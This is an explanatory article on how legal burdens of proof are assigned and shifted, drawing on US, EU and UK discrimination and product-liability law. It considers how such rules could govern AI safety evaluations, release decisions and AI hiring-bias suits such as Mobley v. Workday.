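# Burden-shifting rules for deciding who must prove an AI system safe or unsafe

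## What a burden of proof is and how it shifts

A burden of proof is a rule that decides which side must prove a disputed fact. That side loses if the fact can't be proved. Every trial uses such rules, and so do many regulatory decisions, such as whether a company may sell a new drug. Lawyers and AI researchers now disagree about how to apply them to artificial intelligence. The burden could fall on the developer, the company that trains an AI model and decides on its release, to show that the model is safe. It could instead fall on a regulator to show that the model is dangerous, or on an affected party, a person or organisation that the model harms or puts at risk, to show this in court. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because tests of what they can do are often inconclusive.

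A burden-shifting rule moves the burden of proof from one side to the other once a particular fact or test result, called the trigger, is established. Any such arrangement also has a default rule, which determines what happens if nobody meets the burden. For an AI model, the default either allows the developer to release it or requires the developer to hold it back.

### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

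Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a judge or jury to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince them, so whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of persuasion alone can decide who wins. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought that a Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan, and they wanted the district to pay for a private school. After three days of evidence, an administrative judge found the case close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and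 ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones asking for relief. It also remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced, so the burden of persuasion will rarely decide a case on its own.

The effect of a burden of proof depends on the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant needs a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Deportation requires "clear and convincing" evidence, and allegations of fraud often do too. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. With each higher standard, the party with the burden loses on a wider range of evidence, including some that favors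 it.

The Court chose the middle standard for confinement. It reasoned that a person who faces an indefinite loss of liberty should not share the risk of a mistake equally with the state. It rejected the higher criminal standard because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet that standard. The same difficulty arises wherever the science is young, and when nobody can meet the standard, whoever bears the burden always loses.

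### Prima facie cases and presumptions

A prima facie case is a first showing strong enough to require an answer from the other side. According to the New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof*, a party that must produce evidence has to make this showing by giving the judge a rational basis for a finding in its favour. The other side can still win, but it can no longer count on winning without responding.

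Sometimes the law helps a party reach that point with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from a proved fact unless the other side disproves it. Andrew Ondecko, one of the claimants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), had mined coal for 31 years and had black lung disease. He did not have to prove that the mines had caused it, because federal regulations presumed this for any miner with the disease who had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, unless the other side showed a different cause.

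Presumptions come in two strengths. Suppose an insurance policy pays for accidental death but not for suicide, the policyholder has died of a gunshot wound, and the law presumes an accident. The insurer produces evidence of suicide that a reasonable jury could believe, and the jury, having heard everything, cannot decide.

If the presumption moves only the burden of production, it disappears once the insurer produces its evidence. Lawyers call this a "bursting bubble". The family must then persuade the jury that the death was an accident, and it loses if the evidence is balanced. If the presumption moves the burden of persuasion, the insurer must persuade the jury that the death was a suicide, and it pays if the evidence is balanced. North Dakota's presumption moved the burden of persuasion, and the Supreme Court applied it to an insurer in a 1959 case discussed in the official notes to *Rule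 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

Rule 301, which governs most presumptions in federal civil cases, shifts only the burden of production. The advisory committee that drafted it wanted to shift the burden of persuasion, and rejected the bursting bubble theory as too "slight and evanescent". A House committee thought that permanently shifting the burden of persuasion went too far, and proposed that juries weigh the presumption as evidence. A Senate committee objected that a presumption is only a way of dealing with evidence, and Congress chose to shift only the burden of production. Even after the bubble bursts, the judge may tell the jury that it may infer the presumed conclusion from the underlying facts.

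California's legislature kept both kinds of presumption and gave a reason for each. Under the California Evidence Code's *Section 600-607* (2009), a presumption that shifts only the burden of production is meant to help the court decide the case at hand, while one that shifts the burden of persuasion carries out a wider public policy, such as protecting people who entrust their property to others. For AI, a legislature that only wants a developer to produce its test results can use the weaker kind, but one that wants the developer to bear the risk of a wrong answer needs the stronger kind.

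### Why the burden falls where it does

Usually, whoever asks for a change to the status quo must justify it. California courts look at four factors when deciding whether to depart from this rule: which party knows the fact to be proved, which party can more easily get evidence about it, what result would be best if nobody proves it, and how probable it is. *Trial Court Burdens of Proof* takes these factors from a 1993 decision of the state's supreme court.

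For AI, the reasons given most often for assigning the burden of proof are knowledge and access. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of compliance rules, finds that several proposals to put the burden on AI model providers share the reasoning that providers should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. Some of these proposals rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

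Courts accept that kind of argument less readily than one might expect. The Schaffers made it too, and the U.S. Supreme Court called it their most plausible point. The Court still ruled against them because federal law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation of their child, sometimes at public expense. A right of access can therefore sometimes substitute for shifting the burden when one side lacks information.

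The California Court of Appeal took a stricter line in *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). A campaign group sued a seller of homeopathic remedies over its advertising for 50 products. The group had tested none of them and asked the court to make the seller prove that they worked. The court refused because anyone could buy the remedies and test them. It explained that California courts shift the burden of persuasion only rarely, when the defendant has probably done wrong and the wrongdoing makes proof practically impossible, as when a defendant has failed to preserve evidence. Even then, the plaintiff must first produce some evidence. The court's reasoning about access applies only partly to AI, because outsiders can often pay to use and test a released model but can test an unreleased one only if the developer lets them.

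The comparison of errors that set the standard of proof in *Addington* can also decide who bears the burden. Someone who worries more about a model helping to start an epidemic than about a delay in useful products will want the developer to prove safety. Someone who thinks the delay would do more harm, perhaps because the model would speed up medical research, will want the regulator to prove danger. The burden can also depend on probability. If a fact is nearly always true, it saves effort to assume it and let the exceptional party object. This argument is weaker for AI than it looks, because although the lack of catastrophes from earlier models is some evidence about the next one, the next one may be able to do things that they could not.

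The California list omits another reason for placing the burden on a party, which is that the party created the risk. Early railway law relied on this reason. Under a Mississippi statute, an injury from a moving train was prima facie evidence that the railroad had been careless. To rebut this, the railroad only had to produce some evidence of care. According to the official notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, the Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1910, partly for public policy reasons arising from the character of the business. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made railroads prove they had been careful, though the notes express doubt that a later court would have done the same.

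### Three settings

These rules developed in court, and they work differently elsewhere. In a lawsuit after harm, an affected party seeks compensation for an injury that has already happened. The court can examine that injury and order the developer to hand over documents. If the affected party fails to prove its claim, it bears the loss.

A regulator that decides before release has to judge a prediction, and the default rule determines whether the public gets the model while the regulator decides. In formal hearings before U.S. federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how those agencies operate, puts the burden of persuasion on the party that proposes an order unless another statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this provision in *Greenwich Collieries* when it struck down the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming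 benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. On the same principle, a legislature could place the burden without mentioning it. The developer would have to persuade the agency if the law forbade release without a permit, but the agency would bear the burden if developers were free to release unless it stopped them.

When a company decides whether to release its own model, it writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results, with no opponent or judge. Here, "burden of proof" is an analogy for what the company has committed to do when the tests are inconclusive. For example, the policy that the AI company Anthropic applied in May 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that level. In effect, Anthropic had to rule out the danger before it could use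 the lighter safeguards.

### An inconclusive biology test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The biology tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for two of its models included uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help, as well as probing by experts, virology tasks, and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Such tests measure the danger only indirectly, because testers do not build actual weapons. A high score on virology questions does not establish that a novice could do the laboratory work, and a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts. Trials with people are expensive and often small, so chance can create or hide a difference between the groups. There is also no agreed score at which help becomes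 dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises the question of whether the tests bear on the real threat at all.

Suppose a developer tests a new model by giving people without laboratory training a written exercise in planning the production of a dangerous virus. Those who use the model do somewhat better than those who have only the internet, but the difference could be due to chance, and biologists disagree about whether the exercise tests the hard parts of producing a virus. Nobody has any other evidence, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not."

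If the developer must prove safety, its test meets the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, so it must hold the model back. It can run a larger trial, or add safeguards and try to prove the narrower claim that the model is safe with them in place. If the model was harmless all along, the public has lost the use of it for that time.

If the regulator must prove danger, the same test is too weak to stop the developer from releasing the model. To block the release, the regulator would need better evidence, which would require access to the model and people able to test it. A mistaken release is discovered only after the model is in use.

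Now suppose that the developer may normally release a model, but an inconclusive test shifts the burden to the developer. The outcome depends on whether the burden of production or the burden of persuasion shifts. If only the burden of production shifts, the developer must offer more evidence, such as an expert analysis of why the test overstates the danger. The regulator must then prove that the model is dangerous, and if the evidence is still balanced, the developer may release it. If the burden of persuasion shifts, the developer may not release the model when the evidence is balanced, just as if it had borne the burden from the start. Under this rule, however, a developer whose test gives a clearly reassuring result never bears the burden.

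The consequence of failing to meet a burden can also be milder than a ban. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model. It had not determined that the model needed these stricter safeguards, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for them. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

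## Discrimination law: when a suspicious pattern must be explained

An employer knows why it rejected a job applicant, but the applicant usually sees only the rejection. Discrimination law lets the applicant rely on a suspicious pattern instead of direct evidence of the employer's reasons, and then requires the employer to respond. Legal systems differ on how much of the burden then shifts to the employer.

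### Three stages in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The order of proof for intentional discrimination comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He protested that the company's employment practices were racist, and joined a "stall-in", in which drivers stopped their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics the next summer, Green applied, and it rejected him because of his protests.

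At the first stage, Green had to prove that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for an open job, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts made a prima facie case, although none of them concerns anyone's motive. At the second stage, the company had to give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and Green's unlawful protest was sufficient. At the third, Green could try to prove that this reason was a pretext. The Court suggested looking for white employees who had done something comparably serious to the company and had kept their jobs. It added that workforce statistics could help but might not settle an individual hiring decision.

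Lower courts disagreed about how much the employer had to prove at the second stage. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a state agency had fired Joyce Burdine and two colleagues, and its director testified that the three did not work well together. An appeals court required the agency to prove that this was the real reason and that the man it kept was better qualified. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both requirements. Only the burden of production moves to the employer, which must present admissible evidence of a lawful reason but need not persuade the court that the reason is true.

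The appeals court had feared that employers would invent reasons, but the Supreme Court thought plaintiffs had enough protection. An employer must give a clear and fairly specific reason, which the plaintiff can then attack, and it will normally want to support that reason with evidence anyway. The plaintiff can also demand documents and see the investigation file of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles such complaints. The Court also explained that the four modest facts are enough to start with because they eliminate the most common innocent reasons for a rejection.

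The U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) shows how light the employer's burden can be. A Missouri halfway house demoted and then fired Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, saying he had broken its rules. The trial judge did not believe that this was the real reason. The halfway house had punished no other supervisor for subordinates' mistakes, it had been lenient with coworkers who committed worse violations, and Hicks's boss had provoked the quarrel that led to the firing. The judge found that there had been a "crusade" to get rid of Hicks, but that Hicks had not proved that race was the motive.

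An appeals court held that Hicks was entitled to win once he had discredited every reason his employer gave. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, five to four. It held that the presumption of discrimination disappeared once the employer produced its reasons, as a "bursting bubble" presumption does under Rule 301. A judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. Hicks objected that this puts an employer who gives a false reason in a better position than one who stays silent. Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that it does, but pointed out that a defendant who files a false answer to a lawsuit also avoids losing by default.

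Sherwyn and Heise (2010) argue in *The Gross Beast of Burden of Proof* that the *Hicks* rule lets careful employers get away with discrimination, while automatic victory for the plaintiff would hold some innocent employers liable. They think automatic victory is the better rule if the aim is to eliminate discrimination.

### Disparate impact

US law puts a heavier burden on employers when a neutral practice has unequal effects, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and a passing test score for all but its lowest-level jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company intended to discriminate. Once they proved the unequal effect, the company had to show that the requirements were a business necessity. It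 could not show that they were related to job performance.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), as the law professor Lesley Wexler describes it, the Supreme Court rewrote the law so that the plaintiff bore the burden of proof on business necessity. The employer only had to produce evidence of a justification. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under that Act, the plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then persuade the court that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative with less unequal effects would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

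The 1991 Act normally requires the plaintiff to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. However, a plaintiff who proves that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process as one practice. The exception predates modern machine learning, but it suits a model whose score nobody can divide into separate criteria.

### The European shift

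European law moves the burden of persuasion in cases of intentional discrimination too. This rule began with a pay dispute at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for things such as flexibility and training. Employees could see what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women.

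In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer must prove its pay practice does not discriminate when two conditions are met: the pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Otherwise, the court reasoned, women could not effectively enforce their right to equal pay, because they could not work out which criterion had caused the gap.

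The EU then wrote a general rule into its directives, first for sex discrimination in 1997, then in 2000 for race and, in employment, for several other grounds. The claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that it did not discriminate. A respondent loses if it offers a plausible reason but cannot persuade the court that it is the true one, so Hicks's employer would probably have lost at that stage.

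An employer's secrecy can also help establish the presumption. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same software job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could take the refusal into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive goes further by requiring an employer that has failed to meet its duties to disclose pay information to prove that it did not discriminate in pay, unless the failure was plainly minor and unintentional.

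Britain adopted the European approach while it was an EU member and has kept it. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, a court must find discrimination if the facts would allow it to do so in the absence of any other explanation, unless the respondent shows that it did not discriminate. Under the Court of Appeal's earlier guidance in *Igen v Wong* (2005), the employer must prove that the protected characteristic played no part whatsoever in its decision. Tribunals should normally expect cogent evidence from the employer because it usually holds the relevant facts.

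A claimant can still fail before the burden moves. Mr Efobi, a Black African postman with qualifications in computing, applied for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at Royal Mail and got none of them. He had no evidence about the race of the people who got the jobs, and Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, and that the tribunal did not have to count the witnesses' absence against Royal Mail. The British rule therefore gives little help to claimants who cannot get evidence of a pattern, though it is generous to those who have some.

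### A hiring algorithm

Suppose an employer screens applicants with an algorithm that passes 40% of one group and 24% of another. The second rate is 0.6 times the first. Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The algorithm would have to pass 32% of the second group to reach that ratio.

The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and the ratio alone can mislead. If each group had 25 applicants, the algorithm passed ten from one and six from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same pass rates would put the gap at more than seven standard deviations. US courts have often treated two or three as significant.

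Suppose the numbers are large, and a qualified woman from the second group sues after the algorithm rejects her. The type of claim she brings determines what she and the employer must prove.

| Claim | What the applicant must prove first | What the employer must do next | Who loses if the evidence on the employer's answer is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, intentional discrimination | She was qualified, and the employer rejected her and kept looking | Produce evidence of a lawful reason | Applicant |
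| US, disparate impact under *Wards Cove* (1989–1991) | The algorithm causes the gap | Produce evidence of a business justification | Applicant |
| US, disparate impact under the 1991 Act | The algorithm causes the gap | Persuade the court that the algorithm is job-related and necessary | Employer |
| EU and UK, direct discrimination | Facts from which a court could infer discrimination | Persuade the court that her group played no part in the decision | Employer |
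| EU and UK, indirect discrimination | The algorithm puts her group, and her, at a disadvantage | Persuade the court that the algorithm is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim | Employer |

In a US claim of intentional discrimination, the employer can meet its burden by answering that the algorithm gave the applicant a low score because her résumé did not mention a required skill. She must then persuade the court that the employer used the algorithm because of her group, and a gap in pass rates between groups will seldom prove that.

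Disparate impact suits her case better. The employer's best evidence would be a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. If the study finds a weak link and experts disagree about whether it is real, the employer loses under the 1991 Act but would have won under *Wards Cove*.

A claimant can bring a British claim for indirect discrimination without knowing how an algorithm works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a skills test required for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could say why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. A direct discrimination claim is harder, because British courts usually want more than a difference in group and a difference in treatment before they shift the burden of proof.

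### Do juries notice?

Some lawyers think that jurors choose the side they prefer and ignore the rules on burdens of proof. Sherwyn and Heise tested this with mock juries. They used another US rule for intentional discrimination, which Congress adopted in 1991 for cases where an employer had several motives. The plaintiff has to prove only that a protected characteristic was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer then bears the burden of persuasion on whether it would have made the same decision anyway. If it proves this, it avoids damages but not the plaintiff's legal fees.

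Cornell undergraduates watched a video of experienced litigators arguing the case of a man who said his employer had denied him a promotion because of his national origin. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of three rooms to hear different instructions, and each student gave a verdict alone. The article lists 551 jurors, but the three groups whose verdicts it reports total 413.

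In the first group, which heard the traditional pretext instruction, 17 of 133 jurors (13%) awarded the plaintiff damages. The second group heard the motivating-factor instruction without the employer's defense, and 32 of 138 (23%) awarded damages, a statistically significant increase. The third group heard the motivating-factor instruction with the defense. In that group, 57 of 142 jurors (40%) found that national origin had been a motivating factor, but 48 of those 57 accepted that the employer would have made the same decision anyway. The remaining nine (6% of the group) awarded damages, a rate not significantly different from the first group's.

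The wording of the instructions clearly mattered, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of moving the burden, because the instructions also changed what the plaintiff had to prove and how many questions the jurors answered. Putting the burden of persuasion on the employer did not help the plaintiff get damages. The second question seems to have given jurors a way to compromise, and the 48 who compromised did not know that they were awarding legal fees. The jurors were also students who decided a single case without deliberating. The study provides good evidence that jurors respond to the questions they have to answer, but only weak evidence about how they treat a balanced case.

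### The law since 2025

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether some plaintiffs should have to prove more at the first stage. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Several appeals courts had required plaintiffs from a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The reasoning was that because this kind of discrimination is rarer, the plaintiff should have to show more before the employer has to answer. The Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

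Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, used the case to criticize the *McDonnell Douglas* framework itself. He argued that judges had made it up without a basis in the text of Title VII. He also thought it a poor fit for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. At that stage a plaintiff should only have to show a genuine dispute about the facts, but the framework leads some courts to demand proof of pretext. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment.

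The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make such enforcement a low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 Act, so employers still bear the burden of persuasion when private plaintiffs sue. Those plaintiffs now have to assemble the statistics without an agency's help.

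*Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard that can be when the employer's tool is an AI product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). He sued Workday in 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted (Bloomberg Government,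 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The same order did not require Workday to hand over its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contracts say that the customers own that data, so the court found that Workday did not control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs must therefore prove the disparity first, without the developer's own tests and while other companies hold much of the raw data. In Europe, the employer's secrecy counted against it in *Danfoss* and could have done so in *Meister*, although a European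 court might also respect legal privilege.

Workday has lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

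The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked the court to certify a class action, and more than 15,000 people have already joined a separate collective claim for age discrimination. Workday opposed both on November 10. Its arguments, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes them, mostly concern the plaintiffs' first burden, which is to prove a disparity. Until they do, Workday does not have to prove that its software is job-related. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation, and that applicants reported the same results whether or not the employer had turned the features on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

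### What carries over to AI safety

Discrimination law can shift a burden based on a pattern because hiring produces many similar decisions and another group to compare against. *Mobley* shows that people cannot use even a countable pattern if they cannot get the records, but the records exist and a court could order someone to produce them.

A trigger modeled on the four-fifths guideline would suit frequent harms from released models, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice, much better than help with a biological weapon. A rare catastrophic capability leaves no population of past victims to count, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the rule. Testing may not reveal the capability either. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to complete a dangerous task and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone else who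 made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The logic of the prima facie case is more useful. Green's four facts justified requiring an answer because they ruled out the common innocent explanations, and a dangerous-capability evaluation can be designed to do the same. A high score on virology questions is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability if the testers have checked that the answers were not in the model's training data and that the questions cover the steps where novices usually fail. The developer could then fairly be required to explain the result, though *Hicks* shows the risk of making that duty too light.

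The European treatment of opacity carries over best, because a regulator can observe whether a developer has disclosed its tests and let outsiders check them without having to measure the danger itself. A regulator could require a developer that withholds its evaluation results to prove that the model is safe, much as the pay transparency directive treats an employer that fails to disclose. If some results would be dangerous to publish, the developer could show them to the regulator in confidence. The rule works only if there is something to disclose, and it doesn't help with a developer that has fully disclosed inconclusive tests.

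## Product liability: when a defect is presumed

Like a rejected job applicant, a person injured by a product often needs evidence that the other side holds. Product liability is the law on who pays for such injuries. In the US and the EU it is largely strict, which means a defendant can be liable without having been careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, does not require proof of a defect.

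A manufacturing defect affects a single item, such as a cracked bottle, while a design defect affects every item. A product can also be defective because its manufacturer failed to warn users about a danger. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so claims about AI will mostly concern design and warnings. Design and warning defects are harder to prove than manufacturing defects because the claimant has no sound copy to compare with the defective one.

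### Accidents that point to a defect

Courts first eased the claimant's burden of proof through the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window above a dealer's shop in Liverpool and struck a man walking past. He could not say who had let it fall. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the dealer had to prove there had been no carelessness.

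In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle broke in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress, as she put it in a refrigerator. The company had delivered the bottle some time before, but the court let Escola use the accident as evidence of carelessness because the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged the bottle after delivery. Most US states only allow the jury to infer carelessness from such an accident. California's Evidence Code goes further by making the inference a presumption, though it shifts only the burden of production.

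Claimants can use similar reasoning to prove a defect under the malfunction doctrine. They do not have to identify the defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and they can rule out the other likely causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2003), a woman had died in a house fire, which her family blamed on the refrigerator's wiring and the defendants blamed on grease on the stove. The family's experts testified that the fire had started in the refrigerator, and New York's highest court held that their testimony was enough for a trial.

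Both doctrines depend on general experience. People know that refrigerators rarely catch fire, but they know much less about how often a well-made AI model gives a harmful answer, and every current model gives some wrong answers. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence of a defect, unless it is so extreme that no acceptable product would make it.

### Who must justify a design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped off and was hit by falling lumber. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms and better protection for the driver. Under the court's first test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, if the claimant proves that the design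 caused the injury, the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The court said that if Barker proved the design had injured him, the burden of persuasion would move to the manufacturer, which would have to justify the design. It reasoned that the relevant evidence, such as the cost and feasibility of a safer design, is mostly technical and that the manufacturer knows it best. A California appeals court rejected a similar argument about King Bio's homeopathic remedies 25 years later, but the campaign group in that case had not proved that the remedies injured anyone.

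In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Courts apply the balancing test to claims about complicated designs, which probably include most claims about AI models.

Many other states are less generous to claimants. State courts often follow the summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its Third Restatement of product liability law, published in 1998, requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant does not have to build a prototype but usually needs an expert. The Restatement makes exceptions, including for malfunctions and for products that violate safety laws.

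The argument for the Restatement's rule is that a design is unreasonable only in comparison with a better one. Without a comparison, a jury could find a useful product defective even though nobody knows how to improve it. The argument against the rule is that the claimant has to do engineering work on a product that someone else designed.

The choice between the two rules could decide an AI case. Suppose a teenager harms himself and his parents argue that a chatbot should have ended its conversations with him about self-harm. Under the Restatement, they must prove that this alternative design was practical and would have left the chatbot useful. To test this, their expert would need access to the model or the means to build something comparable. Under *Barker*, once the parents prove that the existing design caused the harm, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its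 risks. If the experts are equally convincing about the alternative, the parents win in California but lose in a state that follows the Restatement.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same quail, and a pellet hit their companion, Charles Summers, in the eye. Both hunters had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not fired it.

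Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the DES her mother took. The drug, prescribed to prevent miscarriage, caused cancer in some of the daughters born afterwards. About 200 companies had sold it, so any one defendant was unlikely to have made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her proceed if she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

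These rules would help only a little with AI. Market share was a fair measure in *Sindell* because every company sold the same drug. AI models differ in what they will help users do, so if an attacker used an unknown model to write malware, each developer's share of the chatbot market would be weak evidence of which one was responsible.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, brings several burden-shifting rules into one statute. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, which ends a long dispute, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). It also makes companies that provide AI systems liable as manufacturers, even if the system runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed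 or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

Two articles help the claimant. Article 9 covers access to evidence and Article 10 covers presumptions, though commentators sometimes confuse them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the evidence consisted of an AI model's logs.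 The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence in return. US claimants already have broad rights to the other side's documents, but many European courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts a significant change in Europe.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Secrecy works against the manufacturer, as it did against the employer in *Danfoss*. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a manufacturer that never ran a safety test has no results to disclose.

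A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. For example, someone burned by a heater could not establish a defect by showing that its label lacked the importer's address, even if the omission broke the law.

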